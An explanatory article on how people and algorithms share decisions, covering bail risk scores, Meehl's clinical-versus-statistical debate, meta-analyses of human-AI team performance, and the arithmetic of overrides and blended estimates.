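# Human-in-the-loop and algorithm-in-the-loop decision making: when human oversight of machine predictions helps

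## What do "human in the loop" and "algorithm in the loop" mean?

Many organisations divide a decision between a computer program and a person. For example, a judge may set bail after a program estimates the chance that the defendant will miss trial, and a bank employee may decide on a loan after software estimates the chance of default. The terms *human in the loop* and *algorithm in the loop* describe two ways of dividing the work. A human in the loop reviews, corrects or teaches a system that otherwise runs by itself. In algorithm-in-the-loop decision making, a person makes the decision, informed by an algorithm's prediction. The algorithm can be anything from a points table on one sheet of paper to a large neural network.

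Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave "algorithm in the loop" its present sense in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They studied *risk scores*, which are an algorithm's estimates of how likely a bad outcome is in a given case. For the criminal defendants awaiting trial in their study, the bad outcome was a missed court date or a new arrest. Research on humans in the loop had developed around tasks such as labelling photos, where people do what the machine does badly and the machine's output is the final product. Green and Chen argued that in bail cases the final product is the judge's decision, which the algorithm is meant to improve.

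This means researchers should measure whether judges who see a risk score decide more accurately and fairly than judges who do not. Most technical work had examined the scores themselves, measuring how accurate they were and whether their errors fell more heavily on one race. Green and Chen called these properties "of only indirect concern" because judges make the detention decisions. A year later, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) made the human's decision the primary outcome to evaluate.

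Judges' decisions can differ widely from an algorithm's risk scores. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes work on Kentucky's bail system by Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In spring 2011, the state's algorithm rated 90 percent of cases low or moderate risk. Judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases, so checking the scores alone would not have shown who was going to jail.

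### Five roles for the person

Albright places decision systems on a spectrum. At one end, people get no algorithmic information. Next they see a prediction, then a prediction with a recommendation, and at the far end a rule dictates the outcome. The spectrum is useful, but it leaves out people who work alongside an automated system without deciding each case, so it helps to distinguish five roles.

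A person may make the decision with a machine's prediction as advice. The standard example is a judge who reads a risk score before setting bail. Another is a clinician who sees a patient's predicted risk of self-harm before deciding whether to admit them. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of the field, calls this "AI-advised human decision-making."

The person may instead approve a decision that the system has already proposed. A loan officer opens an application and finds "decline" filled in, because the predicted risk of default exceeds the firm's threshold. That decision stands unless she changes it. Green and Chen built a laboratory version of this arrangement for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, in which the answer form opened with the algorithm's number already selected. They also noted that some courts treat the score as the presumptive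 answer and make judges justify any departure from it.

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that the step from advice to proposal matters. Judges there already saw whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the legislature added a recommendation of no money bail for the low and moderate groups. Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with defendants just above it. McKay reports that lenient decisions rose by 50 percent just below the cut-off and did not change just above it, although the algorithm's predictions were the same as before. Albright's explanation is that judges could now share the blame with the legislature if a release went wrong.

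In a third arrangement, the person decides only the cases that the system sends to them. A sorting machine at a post office reads most addresses and sends the illegible envelopes to a clerk, who never sees the rest. The rule that splits the cases is called *deferral*.

Monitoring is a different role, in which the person normally does nothing and must notice when something goes wrong, as with the driver of a self-driving car or a pilot with the autopilot on.

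Finally, a person can teach the model. For example, a spam filter can learn from the emails that people mark as spam. When a person repeatedly labels examples, or corrects or adjusts the model, and sees the effect each time, researchers call this *interactive machine learning*.

Deciding with advice is a clear example of an algorithm in the loop. Taking referred cases, monitoring and teaching are forms of human in the loop. Approval is a borderline case. The loan officer formally makes the decision, but if she changes only one proposal in a thousand, it is probably more accurate to say she is reviewing an automated system.

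### Three things to compare

Judging any of these arrangements requires measuring how well the person does alone, how well the algorithm does alone, and how well they do together. The figures below are invented.

| Who decides | Correct decisions in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 |
| Algorithm alone | 80 |
| Person with the algorithm | 76 |

The person does better with the algorithm than alone, which is called *augmentation*. *Complementarity*, which some papers call synergy, is stricter because it requires the two together to do better than either alone. The pair in this example doesn't meet that standard, since the algorithm alone would have got 80 cases right.

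Which standard matters depends on the alternatives. If a judge has to make the decision, the algorithm can't decide alone, so augmentation is the relevant test. But if a firm could let the software decide alone, involving a person means four fewer correct decisions in every hundred, and the firm needs a reason other than accuracy to pay for one. The first row can also change over time, because people who work with automation for long enough may lose some of their unaided ability, which is known as *deskilling*.

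The invented pattern has a real counterpart. In their first experiment Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would break the terms of release. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score. The researchers graded every estimate by the formula

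reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 50% for a defendant who kept the terms therefore earned 0.75. People without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the score alone averaged 0.807. So the score carried people about three-fifths of the way from their own level to the algorithm's, and then they stopped. These were laypeople working through 25 cases in about 20 minutes, with a simple model of five inputs, and judges may behave differently.

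The experiment also had to leave out every defendant whom a court had detained, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed trial if released. This problem, called *selective labels*, occurs when outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. Lenders face it too, because they can't observe whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

### Following advice and rejecting it

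The totals do not show how the person lost those four decisions. To find out, we need to check in each case whether the advice was right and whether the person took it. An *override* is a decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. Here are the same 100 invented cases, each with a yes-or-no decision.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | 70 correct decisions | 10 errors: underreliance |
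| Advice wrong (20 cases) | 14 errors: overreliance | 6 correct decisions |

*Overreliance* means following the algorithm when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The person in the table made 16 overrides. Six corrected an error and ten replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so the total correct is 80 + 6 − 10 = 76. In a yes-or-no decision, a person improves on the algorithm only if more than half of the overrides are right. The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether oversight was good or bad, because that depends on which cases the person overrode.

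Overreliance and underreliance can result from two tendencies in people. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it produces overreliance. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into omission errors, in which the person fails to notice that the system has gone wrong, and commission errors, in which the person follows the system without considering evidence against it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer human judgement to a better algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err, and it produces underreliance. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias, because a careful reviewer will still follow some wrong advice when nothing in the file reveals the mistake.

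Where the advice is a probability, the table needs adapting. A score of 40% is neither right nor wrong about one defendant, and people can move part of the way towards it. Green and Chen therefore measured influence as a fraction:

influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) ÷ (score − estimate without it)

If people would have predicted 30% without the score, the score is 50%, and people who see it predict 42%, its influence is 0.6. An influence of 0 means that they ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement, and their predictions would have been more accurate if they had given it even more.

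### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about this long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. For each man, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

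By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed them in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction a person weighs the facts in their head; in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. The quarrel was over how to combine facts, and a person might well have gathered them. One formula in this literature, for the outcome of electroshock therapy, ran on psychiatrists' own rather vague ratings of their patients and still beat the psychiatric staff's forecasts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recall that in every study Meehl found, the statistical method did as well as the clinician or better. (They add that one study which he had scored for the clinicians should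 have counted as a tie.)

Later reviews reached similar results. Grove and Meehl summarised 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one side if the gap was about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct, a threshold they admit was somewhat arbitrary. The full report of that review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. Meehl was not a neutral judge of his own thesis, and nearly half the studies were ties. The evidence supports the claim that the formula seldom loses, which is weaker than the claim that it always wins. A tie still favours whichever method is cheaper.

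Meehl supplied the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. The broken leg is the standard example of *private information*, meaning facts about a case that the person has and the algorithm does not. Such information is the main reason to expect that a person could improve on a good algorithm's accuracy.

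The broken leg, though, is a demanding example because it is certain, obviously relevant to the outcome, and too rare for the formula to have included. Most of what a person knows beyond the formula, such as an impression from an interview or a detail that seems telling, does not meet all three conditions. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more, yet they outperformed it in only 8 studies. The tallies don't show whether the extra information seldom contained a fact like the broken leg or the clinicians saw such facts where there were none.

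### Reasons other than accuracy

A shared decision can be judged on more than accuracy. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits* proposes three criteria for people who use an algorithm. *Accuracy* requires them to predict better with the algorithm than without it, which is augmentation, not complementarity. *Reliability* requires them to judge correctly how well they and the algorithm perform, and to rely on the algorithm more or less accordingly. *Fairness* requires them to use it without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes, so it depends on the user as well as the tool. If people raise their estimates more readily for black defendants when a score suggests it, the result is unfair even if the score itself is fair.

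Of the three, reliability matters most to arguments for oversight, because a person who cannot tell good advice from bad has no basis for overriding it. In an experiment that tested several ways of presenting the score, participants consistently met only the first criterion and failed this one. Green and Chen describe the danger as an "empty cycle of oversight", in which an institution adopts an algorithm because human judgement is poor and then asks the same people to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

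Green and Chen did not claim that the list was complete. It takes the prediction task for granted, and a decision usually involves more than a prediction. A judge setting bail has to balance the risk of a missed trial against the defendant's liberty. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that better predictions may not produce better decisions if they draw officials' attention to risk and away from everything else.

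Accountability is another reason to involve a person. Someone should have to explain and answer for a decision to detain a defendant or stop a benefit, which a formula cannot do. But automation can weaken this accountability. Researchers call it a "moral buffer" when operators feel less responsible because the machine seems to be in charge, and a "moral crumple zone" when operators take blame that belongs to the system's designers.

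A human reviewer can also give people a chance to contest a decision. If an agency stops a claimant's payments because it confused her file with someone else's, she needs a person who can listen, check the record and reverse the decision. Theories of procedural justice include both accuracy and correctability among the marks of a fair decision, and a process can have one without the other. An agency might therefore reasonably keep a human reviewer who doesn't improve average accuracy, and the same reason can justify a law that requires one. But the reviewer needs the time and authority to change the result, or the claimant still has no remedy.

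## Do people using an algorithm beat the better of the two alone?

In the experiments researchers have pooled so far, people using an algorithm do somewhat worse on average than the better of the two alone. They usually do better than people working without an algorithm (augmentation), but they don't normally outperform both (complementarity).

The main evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The first search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 met these conditions. Those papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of a system, for a total of 370 results. The tasks included diagnosing medical cases, spotting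 deepfakes and forecasting demand.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 would be a gain of about 6 points, and a g of −0.23 would be a loss of about 2.

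People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Leaving out any one paper keeps the estimate of the loss between −0.28 and −0.19. The gain over people alone is less certain, because the smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing studies go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for the loss.

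### Who was better to begin with

The results differed sharply depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| Person with AI, compared with | AI better alone (249 results) | Person better alone (121 results) |
|---|---|---|
| the person alone | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| the better of the two | −0.54 | 0.46 |

AI advice helped both groups, as the top row shows, and it helped more where the AI was better alone. People there still fell short because they had to beat the AI's performance rather than their own unaided performance. Where the person was better alone, "the better of the two" is the person, so both figures in the right-hand column estimate the same quantity. They differ slightly because of how the statistical model shares information between groups. When Vaccaro and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, both figures were 0.39.

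The gain in the right-hand column still needs explaining. In a yes-or-no task, someone can improve by listening to a less accurate adviser only if they take the good advice and reject much of the bad. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and others. It kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across tasks, which included telling fake hotel reviews from real ones and classifying images of birds.

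| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI alone got 73 of every 100 answers right on both the hotel review and bird tasks. Participants using the AI got 69 right on hotel reviews, so their harmful overrides outnumbered their helpful ones by 4. On birds they got 90 right, so helpful overrides outnumbered harmful ones by 17. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

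Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for judging who was right when they disagreed with the AI. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis, and the bird and review tasks differ in more than the participants' skill. Anyone can check the AI's answer against the bird's markings in the picture, but a well-written fake review may contain no visible clue.

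### Kinds of task

Most of the experiments involved decisions, in which participants chose from a set of options or gave a number. Here the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, the pair did better by an estimated 0.19. That gain is uncertain, because there were only 34 such results and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked the final answer, so there was no such routine part to hand over.

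People using an algorithm fell furthest short of the better of the two alone on tasks with purely numerical data, where g was −1.08 across 24 results. This fits the older finding that formulas combine recorded facts at least as well as clinicians do.

Several features that designers care about made no significant difference to the loss. It was 0.25 when the AI explained its answers and 0.21 when it did not. The loss was smaller when the AI showed its confidence (0.12 against 0.29), but the gap could be due to chance. It was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts. These comparisons are between different experiments with different tasks, so they show that adding explanations has not reliably produced complementarity, but a particular explanation could still help.

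### How far the average can be trusted

An average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular system. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance differences in who took part. The standard deviation of the underlying effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and algorithm together beat both the person alone and the algorithm alone in 140 of 315 results. Complementarity is therefore fairly common in the laboratory, but designers should not expect it by default.

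The baseline is also stricter than the choice most organisations face. A hospital may have to choose between a doctor and an algorithm before both have been tested, when it can't know for certain which is better. Chance can also raise the baseline, because even if the two are equally good, one will score higher in a given experiment, and the pair then has to beat that score.

A hospital that can't run a test first might compare the pair with the AI alone across all the tasks. The pooled estimate for that comparison was a gain of 0.30 for the teams, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, although the university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), stated that the teams did not surpass AI systems working alone. An organisation that had given all of these tasks to software, regardless of how good it was, would probably have done no better than the teams did, and may have done worse.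 The loss of 0.54 applies to an organisation that already knows its software is better than its staff.

Another objection, which a referee raised in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, is that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare disasters, not to raise average accuracy, which an algorithm may already maximise. The referee added that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. The authors accepted the point and added a passage recommending measures that weight each error by the harm it does. They also said that when the stakes are high, it is appropriate to compare people using an algorithm with people alone as well.

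The meta-analysis did not rescore the experiments, many of which measured only overall accuracy, so it can't show whether people catch rare but serious mistakes. The referee's argument doesn't show that they do either. It gives a reason to keep a person involved, but most of these experiments did not test that reason.

The same referee suspected that researchers tend to pick tasks on which AI performs well. If so, the sample contains too many cases in which the person had little to add, and the average result is worse than it would be across all the work that people and machines might share.

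The sample is narrow in another way. In more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is algorithm-in-the-loop decision making in its plainest form. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average was a gain of 0.22, but with four results between them the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the individual cases are more informative:

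- Physical therapists corrected the features that an AI had extracted about a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
- An image classifier kept the pictures on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed on the rest, which is deferral. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the classifier.
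- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8).

In the two successes, the people and the algorithm each did something better than the other. The editors started from a draft weaker than what they would have written themselves and didn't fully repair it.

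### Learning from outcomes

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI without finding out whether it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice round and no feedback on outcomes. Participants received feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, which supplied 98 of the 370 results.

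The researchers then compared results with and without feedback, using a statistical method that also accounts for publication bias. The figures below compare the pair with the better of the two alone, as before.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

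The top row is weak evidence, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. That ratio rose to 21 in studies with explanations, while feedback made no detectable difference in studies without them. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can also find out how reliable the AI is. If they are right, explanations may have made little difference on average in the 2024 analysis because they helped when people could check the AI's reliability and hurt when they could not.

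The evidence on feedback warrants caution because none of the 74 papers assigned it at random, and the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the effect stayed in the same direction. But the gain of 0.30 rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. In three studies that had released data on each successive case, they also found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when the task gave them usable signals. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

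Even if the effect is real, some institutions will find it hard to use. In nearly all the feedback results, participants learned the right answer after every case. A judge may wait months to learn whether a released defendant came back to court, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done, which is known as the selective labels problem. A firm that checks product photographs could supply feedback much more easily.

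The same recoding shows that the experiments were very unlike many real workplaces. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings in which participants had only one task. Only two came from systems that carried out their own proposal unless the person vetoed it, although approval often works that way in practice.

### Language models

The 2024 meta-analysis contains little evidence about chatbots. An early draft included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, but the authors dropped them after a referee found them less convincing than the review of past studies. Results were better in studies published later. The pair fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.56 in 2020 and 0.47 in 2021, matched it in 2022, and beat it by 0.11 in the first half of 2023, though the interval for that last figure included zero. The authors called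 this a possible sign of progress, but slow compared with the progress of the AI systems themselves.

Newer evidence does not continue that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. All the experiments tested generative AI, and almost none were in their earlier sample. People with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), close to the earlier 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

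The later figure isn't clearly worse than the earlier −0.23, since the intervals overlap, but it makes it hard to argue that older, clumsier software caused the original loss. It comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, the ones that measured the AI alone. The other 397 could have detected augmentation but not a failure of complementarity. Firms that compare staff with and without an AI tool, but never test the tool by itself, can't detect that failure either.

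An encouraging result from 2024 looks weaker in the newer experiments. As in 2024, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such wide margin when the person was stronger. The person alone is the standard to beat in those cases, so the new data give less reason to expect a skilled person to gain much from a weaker AI.

Experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI had better results on both comparisons, and this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers examined many such factors without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They treat the differences as ideas for future experiments.

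The analysis is also open to doubt because AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes among the figures it checked from 30 papers. But two models can make the same mistake, and nobody outside the team has yet audited the results on a large scale.

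The pooled loss also combines experiments that measured quality with experiments that measured speed. A person who reads and corrects a model's draft will almost always take longer than the model alone. That delay may be acceptable if the document improves, but a loss on quality means that the review made the document worse.

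## When can a person add anything to an accurate algorithm?

The experiments show that people often fall short of a good algorithm, and some simple arithmetic helps to explain why. In a yes-or-no task, as the earlier example of 100 cases showed, a person improves on the algorithm only if more than half of the overrides are right. The size of the change also depends on how often the person overrides. If the person overrides a share k of all cases, and a share p of those overrides are right, then

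change in accuracy = kp − k(1 − p) = k(2p − 1)

For example, an algorithm might be right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and a person might override 100 of the 1,000 predictions. If 40 overrides are right and 60 are wrong, the number of correct decisions falls to 830, or 83%. If 65 are right and 35 are wrong, it rises to 880, or 88%.

This algorithm is wrong in only 15% of cases, so overrides chosen at random would be right only 15% of the time. To be right half the time, the person has to react to a warning sign that is 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7, times as common among the algorithm's errors as among its correct answers. For example, a sign that appears in 40% of the errors can appear in no more than about 7% of the correct answers. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, the sign has to be 19 times as common among the errors. A broken leg would be a strong enough sign in both cases, but an impression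 from an interview might be too weak even for the less accurate algorithm.

The rule also applies to each group of overrides separately. Suppose a person is right in 40 of 50 overrides of one kind and 20 of 50 overrides of another kind. The two kinds together add 20 correct decisions, but the first kind alone would have added 30.

### When one error costs more than the other

The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that an algorithm recommends sending a patient home and a doctor is thinking of admitting her. Let p be the chance that she needs hospital care, C_FN the cost of a false negative (sending home someone who needed care) and C_FP the cost of a false positive (a needless admission). Changing the "no" to a "yes" pays when

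p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which means p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a patient is ten times as bad as a needless admission, the threshold for admitting is a risk of 1/11, or about 9%. The doctor could be wrong about nine out of ten patients she admits against the algorithm's advice and still be right to admit them. To send home patients the algorithm would admit, she would need to be right more than 91% of the time.

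Costs can reverse a comparison between people and an algorithm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. About 42% of them had a bad outcome, which meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The researchers compared the doctors' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a points score from 0 to 23 based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The published rates imply these approximate figures for every 1,000 patients:

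| Who decides | Accuracy | Patients wrongly sent home | Needless admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 4 | 440 |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 79% | 113 | 93 |

The score is far more accurate, but the doctors sent home about 109 fewer patients who needed care, while admitting nearly 350 more who didn't. Their decisions were better if missing a patient who needs care is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission. But guidelines use a much lower cut-off than 7. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with 99% for the doctors, with about 50 fewer needless admissions per 1,000. So most of the doctors' apparent advantage over the cut-off of 7 came from admitting more patients, which a lower cut-off also does.

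### Blending two estimates

When the task is to estimate a number, such as next month's sales, nobody has to choose between the person and the algorithm, because a weighted average can use both. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The algorithm's errors have a standard deviation (spread) of σ_A, the person's have a spread of σ_P, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. With weight w on the person and 1 − w on the algorithm,

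error variance = (1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_P² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_P

The variance is smallest when

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_P) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_P² − 2ρσ_Aσ_P)

Here are the results when the algorithm's spread is 1 and the person's is 1.5. The algorithm alone has an error variance of 1.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
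| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

If the errors are unrelated, the best blend gives the less accurate person almost a third of the weight and reduces the variance by 31%. At a correlation of 0.5, the best blend reduces it by only 4%, and equal averaging does worse than the algorithm alone. The person's best weight falls to zero when the correlation reaches σ_A ÷ σ_P, the ratio of the algorithm's error spread to the person's, which is 0.67 here. Above that, the weight is negative, so the best estimate would move away from the person's answer.

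An organisation can't choose the weight without knowing the correlation. Measuring the correlation requires recording the person's estimates before that person sees the algorithm's, which many workplaces never do.

### Shared evidence

Errors are correlated when two judges rely on the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this by assuming that there are many small clues about an unknown quantity, and that the person and the AI each average the clues they have. If the AI has all of the person's clues and some others, the correlation between their errors equals the spread of the AI's errors divided by the spread of the person's. At exactly that correlation, the person's estimate deserves no weight.

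A person can add a lot to an algorithm's prediction by bringing independent evidence. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on a scan, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. Economists call the mistake of treating such overlapping evidence as independent *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it, including one of radiologists.

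Their general result splits the benefit of the AI into two parts:

person's loss alone − person's loss with the AI = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly

Here "loss" means expected error. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would have no cost to subtract, so the AI could never harm her decisions. A person who neglects correlation counts the shared clues twice. Let λ be the *overlap*, the share of the AI's clues that she already has. Write τ_P and τ_A for the precision of the person's and the AI's evidence (one divided by its error variance), and τ_0 for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand. The expected squared errors are

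- person alone: 1 ÷ (τ_0 + τ_P)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (τ_0 + τ_A)
- person with the AI: 1 ÷ T + 2λτ_A ÷ T², where T = τ_0 + τ_P + τ_A

To show who should decide, the table gives the range of AI precision in which each of the three arrangements is best, with τ_0 and τ_P set to 1.

| Overlap | Person alone | Person with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
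| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When less than half of the AI's clues are familiar to the person, even a weak AI helps her. When more than half are familiar, double-counting them with a weak AI does more harm than the new clues do good. Above a second threshold, 0.75 in this example, the person with the AI is never the best choice, and either the person or the AI, whichever is more precise, should decide alone.

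In this model, double-counting raises her expected squared error by at most an eighth, even if she already has all the AI's clues. A larger loss would require some other mistake, such as misjudging how reliable the AI is.

Amin and colleagues also conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, letting the AI decide alone will eventually be best. That requires the AI to keep finding new clues. Suppose the person has 50 clues and the AI has access to 50, of which 10 are shared. Under the table's other assumptions, the AI would need about 155 clues before it should decide alone, but it has access to only 50. The conclusion may therefore not hold in jobs where people learn a lot that no database records. The researchers have not measured overlap in any real occupation and list that as future work.

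Designers might also reduce the double-counting. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) proposes an algorithm that points out a few important facts about a case and leaves the person to add their own knowledge. In a simulation with housing data, a reader who took ten highlighted facts at face value did better than one who saw all 43.

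### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no simple rule can safely combine two judges' predictions for yes-or-no decisions, even when both judges are *calibrated*. A judge is calibrated if, when they put the chance of "yes" at 80%, the answer is yes in 80% of those cases.

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each have 100 patients, and a doctor and an algorithm estimate each patient's chance of being ill.

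| Algorithm's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Patients | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

At both hospitals, the doctor and the algorithm are calibrated, and each alone is right about 70 patients. If each hospital averages the two estimates and treats every patient whose average is above 50%, it will treat all the patients on whom the doctor and the algorithm disagree, because their average is 60%. At hospital B, all 20 of those patients are ill, and this rule is correct for 80 patients. At hospital A, all 20 are healthy, and the rule is correct for only 60, fewer than the doctor or the algorithm alone.

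Following the more confident judge gives the same results, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. Treating only the patients whom both judges rate at 80% reverses the results, so that 80 decisions are right at hospital A and 60 at hospital B. The doctor and the algorithm each have the same record at both hospitals, so choosing between the rules requires a record of how often patients are ill when the two disagree.

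Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for combining a doctor's and an algorithm's estimates can do worse than both on some set of cases, unless the rule always follows the same one. To construct such a set, they find a pair of estimates at which the rule sides against the doctor, and make the doctor right whenever that pair occurs. They do the same for the algorithm, then mix the two sets of cases.

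The theorem has one exception. Following a calibrated judge is always safe when that judge is completely certain, giving a chance of exactly 0% or 100%. An estimate of 95% isn't enough, because the judge may be right much less than 95% of the time in cases where the other judge disagrees. This supports having one party make the decisions and the other correct only obvious errors, as in the broken-leg example.

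The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show how often real workplaces resemble hospital A. It also assumes that the rule uses nothing except the two estimates, whereas a doctor who has examined the patient may know why the algorithm's estimate is wrong. Several other conditions make a safe combination possible:

- If the judges' errors are independent, and each judge is right more often than not, a majority vote of several judges is more accurate than any one of them.
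- If there are records of both judges' estimates and the outcomes, a system can learn whom to follow in which cases, as learned deferral rules do.
- If the goal is a good probability and the score is squared error, the average of the two estimates is never worse than the less accurate one.

### Testing whether experts know something more

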